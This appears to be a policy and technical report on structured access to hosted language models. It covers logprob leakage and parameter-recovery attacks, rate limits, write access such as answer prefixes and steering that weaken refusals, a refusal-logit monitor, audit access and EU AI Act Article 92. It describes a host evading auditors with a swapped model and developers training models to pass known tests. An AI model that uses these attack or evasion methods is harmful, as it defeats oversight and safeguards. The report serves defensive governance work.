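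A provider could avoid this by selecting the top 20 tokens and computing their logprobs before it applies any bias, ban or grammar, and by hiding the logprob of any chosen token outside that list. Each new prompt to a model of width 4,096 would then introduce 4,096 unknown numbers, the entries of its hidden state, and reveal only 20 logprobs, which is too few for the rank calculation. Developers could still estimate uncertainty, compare labels that both appear in the list, and monitor the model for changes. An attacker who can set logit bias could still learn from the model's choice of token, so the provider would have to limit logit bias separately. This combination follows from the algebra above but would need testing against real attacks.

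Rounding logprobs to two decimals is a weaker defense than it looks, though honest users would hardly notice it. NightVision worked on models that compute in the common bfloat16 format, which already rounds any logit between 8 and 16 to the nearest multiple of 0.0625.

Noise large enough to hinder an attacker also makes the probabilities less accurate for customers. An error of up to 0.1 in either direction in Canberra's logprob can turn a probability of 0.64 into anything from 0.58 to 0.71. An attacker who can repeat a query can also average the noise away. The provider could prevent this by always adding the same error to the same prompt and token. Logprob tracking would still work, because it only compares logprobs from the same prompt, but confidence scores would still be wrong.

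Limiting how often a customer can repeat a prompt suits this problem better. NightVision may sample one prompt a million times, while hourly monitoring needs 24 requests a day and semantic entropy needs about ten per question. A limit of 1,000 identical prompts per day would affect almost no honest customers, but a single account would need 1,000 days to collect a million samples. An attacker with a thousand accounts could get around this limit, so the provider would have to count identical prompts across accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a shared record of queries creates privacy risks.

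Monitoring queries for suspicious patterns affects honest users only when it flags one of them by mistake, but researchers have often found ways to evade such detectors. A provider that can recognise an attacker's queries can also recognise an auditor's. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest host could answer suspected tests with the advertised model and other queries with a cheaper one. Auditors therefore have good reason to make their queries look like ordinary traffic, which makes monitoring harder for honest providers.

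## Deciding who gets which access, and with what safeguards

Auditors and attackers can send identical queries, so a provider cannot base its rules on the queries alone. It must also decide who gets each kind of access, for what purpose and under what conditions. Researchers call this structured access, a term Bucknall and Trager take from Shevlane. Shevlane defined it as a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a system and from modifying or copying it to escape the restrictions.

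### A procedure in five steps

A provider can treat every request for access in the same way, whether it comes from a customer, a researcher or an auditor:

1. **Name the task.** "We need logprobs" names a feature. "We need to know which doses a pharmacist should check" names a task, and logprobs are only one way to do it.
2. **Find the least access that serves the task**, by trying it. A sensible order is text alone, a score that the server computes, the top 20 logprobs, the logprobs of a fixed list of tokens, full distributions, probes that run on the server, and raw hidden states. Any write access needs its own justification.
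3. **List what this access leaks and what misuse it permits.** Leaks can concern the model's parameters, a hidden prompt or the training data.
4. **Choose a safeguard for each item on the list.** A safeguard that matches no item only adds cost.
5. **Set a date for review**, and name events that would bring it forward, such as a new model, a new tokenizer or a security incident.

Bucknall and Trager call the goal of the second step "minimally sufficient access". This goal suits users who already know their method, but it is harder to apply to exploratory research, because researchers can't list in advance the values they will want to see. One interpretability researcher told Bucknall and Trager that "at least at our current level of understanding, you'd need everything". A provider can give such a researcher broad access for a short time in a closely controlled place. This is more honest than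 asking for a precise list, which the researcher would have to invent.

### What write access can undo

Reading logprobs or hidden states does not change the model's reply, though it may help someone search for prompts on which the model fails. Controlling answer prefixes, token selection or hidden states can directly weaken the model's refusals. O'Reilly's article argues for answer prefixes but acknowledges that attacks through them work very well.

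Supporters of write access reply that classifiers still screen the input and output. A classifier that reads the finished text does work largely as before, however the user influenced the model, but a text classifier screening the input cannot read a steering vector or a vector prompt. Classifiers also miss some harmful requests, leaving the model to refuse them. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive, the classifiers miss 50, and the model refuses 45 of those, so five succeed. If write access lowers the model's refusal rate from 90% to 20%, 40 succeed, although the classifiers work as well as before. The loss of protection would be smaller if the model and the classifiers tended to miss the same requests, because the model's refusals would already have been adding little.

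The other common reply is that open-weight models already allow all of this. This reply is strong for a company that hosts such a model, since a customer it turns away can rent the same model elsewhere or download it. It also applies to a closed model that is no more capable than the open ones, but not to one that can do dangerous things no open model can. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Weaker open models don't justify letting anonymous customers steer a model like that. As open models improve, though, the reply will apply to more closed ones, which is one reason to give every restriction a review date.

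The appropriate level of access also depends on the kind of control. A JSON schema for invoices leaves little room for harm, and a provider can inspect it before use. A steering vector of 8,192 numbers is much harder to inspect. Providers can therefore offer schemas widely but limit steering to vectors they have tested.

### What openness makes safer

Closing an interface also reduces safety in some ways. Without logprobs, developers lose the least compute-intensive way to detect when a model is uncertain and refer the case to a person. Outside monitors lose a warning signal, and independent researchers can't use the interface to study the models most people use.

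*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that depends on this kind of access. At each step of a reply, it compares the average logit of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", with that of words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry". The researchers tested it on four open models and three types of attack, with 60 harmful prompts for each combination of model and attack. A simple rule that used this comparison to stop replies early cut the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. It raised no false alarms on ordinary harmless requests, though harmless requests in the same format as the attacks were harder to distinguish from them. The rule made no difference against one of the three attack types.

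The monitor does not work with the short lists of probable tokens that commercial APIs return. For Llama-3.1-8B, it uses lists of 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. When Park and colleagues kept only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, about one of the 51 refusal tokens (2% to 3%) remained. The truncated signal matched the full one on whether refusal or compliance was ahead 52% to 58% of the time, hardly better than chance. For one type of attack, even keeping 200 tokens did not restore the signal.

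This result concerns one monitor on one small model, and twenty candidates are enough for many other purposes, such as comparing two labels. But a top-20 list would have given this monitor almost no useful information, even though it would have looked like a reasonable compromise. This is why a provider should test the most limited access on the actual task.

Park and colleagues point out that the monitor could also work with only the logprobs of its own 103 tokens. At four bytes each, these take 412 bytes per position, compared with 512 kilobytes for the whole vocabulary. A fixed list also reveals little about the model's size, since 103 tokens are too few to reveal a width of 4,096. The provider would have to choose the list and keep it fixed, because a customer who could choose new tokens for every request could assemble the full distribution.

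Better still, the server could compute the comparison and return one number per token. It should send this number to the company that runs the monitor but not to the people whose prompts the monitor checks, because they could use it to see how close they had come to getting past a refusal.

### What researchers need

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers. Only six of the papers studied a model solely through an API. None of those six was about interpretability or about alignment, the effort to make models follow their users' intentions. Researchers in these two fields worked on open models or on models that their own organisations had built.

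Seven interviewees, all academics, said access often determined which projects they pursued. Eight said APIs lacked basic information about the models. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned that the developer had not used that method on the model.

From these results Bucknall and Trager derive a "research API", a service for approved researchers with five features beyond ordinary sampling:

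- information about a model's size, training and data, including exactly which model is answering
- logits, and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available after new releases, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of how the provider carries it out
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

This core list omits hidden states, although the survey found that interpretability research depends on them. The interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could support such work safely. One thought researchers could map a model's internal structure without seeing the actual numbers. Another expected any useful interface to reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

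The survey is better evidence of what access researchers used than of what access would have helped them. A team that cannot get logits will design a study without them, and the paper will then count as evidence that text was enough. The sample started from papers by five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so it may also underrepresent researchers with no connection to those organisations. The survey is also old for this field. In 2023 an interviewee said that no interpretability method was practical on the largest models, but by the end of 2024 Goodfire was selling access to the features of a 70-billion-parameter model.

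To limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, Bucknall and Trager suggest giving more sensitive access to more trusted researchers, for example under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could decide each case. They admit that someone would have to define research and decide who qualifies for each level of access. A well-known laboratory can qualify more easily than a student with a good idea, so a fair scheme needs written criteria and a way to appeal.

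### What an audit misses from outside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than prompts and replies. Their main objections to black-box audits are these:

- An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and rare failures may lie outside the sample.
- The parts of a system are inseparable from outside. If a filter blocks every dangerous prompt, the auditor cannot tell whether the model behind it would have refused.
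- A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them while the underlying fault remains.
- A model's explanation of its own decision often does not match how it reached that decision.

White-box access lets auditors use gradients to search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model to find out whether a harmful ability is absent or merely suppressed. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. This can be the most efficient kind of access. If the documents show that a developer collected ratings from an unrepresentative group, for instance, the auditor knows which biases to test for.

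The paper is persuasive about what black-box methods cannot do, but it does not show how much more an auditor would find in practice with greater access. It surveys techniques and does not compare audits of the same system at different levels of access. Interpretability methods can also mislead, as the wrongly labelled features in sparse autoencoders show. The paper's easiest recommendation to adopt is that auditors should publish what access they had. This matters because a finding of no dangerous behaviour is much weaker evidence after a week of prompting than after a month with the weights.

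Casper and colleagues propose three ways to give auditors access to a model while keeping it from leaking. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. They might write their tests on a mock model and send the code to the provider, which runs it on the real one. For work that needs unrestricted access, auditors can come to a secure room at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can require confidentiality and prohibit conflicts of interest, as rules for financial auditors already do. The paper points out that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

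Nobody has yet worked out in detail the levels of access between text alone and full access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists two gaps: which kinds of research each intermediate level would support, and how much each would add to the risks of text access. The paper also describes how combining trusted hardware and cryptography might let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, but found no established practice for such evaluations.

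*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard research access protocols that reveal the minimum needed for monitoring and keep proprietary details hidden. It asks cloud companies to build such "controlled observability interfaces" into their services. A common standard would spare auditors from writing new tools for every provider. The proposal does not specify which signals the interface should carry, and choosing them is the difficult part, as the failure of the top-20 list shows. The refusal score and a record of which filters acted on a request would be good candidates.

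### Goodfire's filtered features

Goodfire applied several of these ideas in Ember, its hosted steering service, which closed in February 2026. Before the launch, it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could apply by email to study the removed features, and the company judged each request individually.

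This arrangement is sensible. Ordinary customers lose little because few of them need a feature for malicious behaviour, but a researcher who studies how models fail may need one. Goodfire described work with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, in which steering helped find a model's weaknesses.

It is harder to judge how well the arrangement worked, because Goodfire's description of its safeguards doesn't include criteria for approving researchers, the number of requests or any test of the filtering. Removing a feature depends on its label, which may be wrong, and several permitted features might together have much the same effect as a removed one. Output filtering was therefore a necessary second layer. The models were open-weight Llama models, so anyone determined to misuse them could have steered a downloaded copy instead. A provider using the same scheme for a stronger closed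 model would need to test combinations of features and publish its criteria.

### What Article 92 lets the Commission demand

Auditors usually have whatever access the provider agrees to, but the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a right to more. Article 92 of the act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can use this power to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the law's scientific panel.

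The article does not mention logits or hidden states. Under a 2026 draft of the detailed rules, access could include model weights, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. That would probably cover hidden states and steering. The Commission has since adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, so the draft's list needs checking against the adopted text, which is published on EUR-Lex.

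The power took effect on August 2, 2026. Before then, the Commission relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. In May, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos. A Commission spokesperson gave no specifics about how officials would keep such access secure. A company that does not comply can now face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

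The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of questions covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. Mondaq describes an Article 92 evaluation as a possible next step if the answers are insufficient. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had begun one.

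The European Commission appears to be preparing to use its right of access. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the models with the greatest risks. The office has also published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. Neither document gives ordinary auditors or researchers a right of access, which belongs only to the Commission and any experts it appoints.

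### A medical software firm

Suppose a firm's software reads doctors' letters, fills in a medication record with the drug, dose and frequency, and decides which entries a pharmacist should check. The firm asks a provider for logprobs and grammars for this task.

A JSON schema is enough to enforce the format, because a medication record has a fixed structure. For the checks, the firm needs the probabilities of the tokens in the drug and dose fields. The top 20 candidates are enough to show that the model gave substantial probability to both 5 and 50 milligrams. The firm does not need full distributions, hidden states or answer prefixes. It should test logprobs with the schema, since the two have not always worked together.

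A trial on 10,000 old entries with known answers can show whether logprobs serve the task. Suppose a check costs $4 and always finds the error, while an unnoticed error costs $1,000 on average. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.4%. In the trial, 6,000 entries score above 0.999, and 12 of them (0.2%) are wrong. Accepting these and checking the other 4,000 costs $12,000 for errors and $16,000 for checks. The total is $28,000, compared with $40,000 for checking everything. But if the model is polarised, it might give 9,900 entries a score above 0.999 and get 99 of them (1%) wrong. Those errors alone would cost $99,000. Logprobs would then be useless for this task, and the provider would have no reason to grant access to them.

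Logprobs could also reveal whether a patient's record was used to train a model. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who gives a medical assistant a rare patient record and sees that the model assigns its tokens almost 100% probability. They conclude that the record was most likely in the training data, but the high probabilities alone don't justify that conclusion, because some models assign very high probabilities to everything. The attacker would need to compare the result with those for similar records that were not in the training data. Still, the risk is real if the firm fine-tunes a model on patient records.

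| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The schema forces the model to invent a missing dose | Every field accepts "not stated", and the record has an option to refuse |
| Logprobs reveal whose records were in the training data | The firm keeps them on its own server and shows hospitals only a "please check" flag |
| Someone steals the firm's password for the API | The provider accepts requests only from the firm's servers and limits identical prompts |
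| The provider changes the model | The firm uses a dated version and checks every entry until it has calibrated a new one |

The provider could grant this access for a year and review it sooner if the model changes. The firm should also plan for the AI Act if it sells in Europe. Its rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

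### An auditor who wants hidden states

Suppose an auditor is checking a provider's claim that its chatbot gives the same factual answers regardless of the user's politics. The auditor starts with the chatbot's text answers, asking each of 2,000 questions twice, once as a conservative and once as a liberal. If no answer changes in substance, the true rate of changes on questions like these is probably below 0.15%. Other kinds of questions could still produce different answers.

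Casper and colleagues use almost the same example to explain what hidden states could add. If no classifier could predict the user's stated politics from the model's internal representations, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to them. Such a classifier, called a probe, will probably succeed, because a model has to represent the sentence "I am a conservative" to interpret it, but that would not show that the information affects the answers. If the probe failed, a different kind might still succeed. The auditor therefore also needs limited write access, to strengthen or weaken the direction that the probe found and see whether the answers change.

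The auditor does not need the raw hidden states for this, and they would reveal the model's width, which is the number of entries in each state. Someone who sees only logits can recover the output matrix W up to an unknown factor, but adding the hidden states would let them recover it exactly. In the Canberra example, the hidden state (1, 2) gave Canberra a logit of 3, and (2, −2) gave it a logit of 0. Anyone who saw both could solve w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 and 2w₁ − 2w₂ = 0 to find Canberra's exact row, (1, 1). For a model 8,192 wide, 8,192 suitable prompts would be enough to recover every row.

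A probe can leak hidden states if the auditor chooses its weights. A probe with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on all the others returns that entry, so 8,192 such probes, one for each entry, would copy the whole vector. The auditor should send labelled examples and let the server train the probe. The server can then return the probe's accuracy on a test set and the text of the steered replies.

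The result would also be more credible if the auditor tested the model both with and without the provider's filters and had proof that it is the model customers use. The contract can protect trade secrets, but it must allow the auditor to publish the findings, the methods and the level of access. If the probe reveals something unexpected, the auditor may then need to examine raw hidden states, which can be done in a secure room. The auditor's access ends when the audit is finished, and a new model requires a new audit.

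### Access tiers

Deciding every request individually would be slow, so a provider can group common combinations into tiers. The limits should depend on the model. A provider that hosts open-weight models could open the first three tiers below to everyone, because its customers can get the same access elsewhere. For a closed model with dangerous capabilities, the provider might restrict even the first tier to customers it has checked.

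| Tier | Reading | Writing | Main safeguards | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any customer | Text; confidence flags that the server computes | JSON schemas | Input and output filters | At each model release |
| 2. Registered developers | Top 20 logprobs, computed before any bias or mask | Grammars that leave room for a refusal | Identity check; limits on identical prompts | Every year |
| 3. Vetted businesses | Refusal scores for monitors; results of approved probes | Answer prefixes; steering from a tested list | Contract; logs; stricter output filters | Every six months |
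| 4. Vetted researchers | Full distributions; results of probes trained on the server; model information | Zeroing and steering of hidden states; fine-tuning | Approval by an independent board; code runs on the provider's servers; limits on exported data | At the end of the project |
| 5. Auditors on site | Raw hidden states, weights and internal documents | Any change to an isolated copy, with filters on or off | Secure room; checks on everything that leaves it; rules on confidentiality and independence | At the end of the audit |
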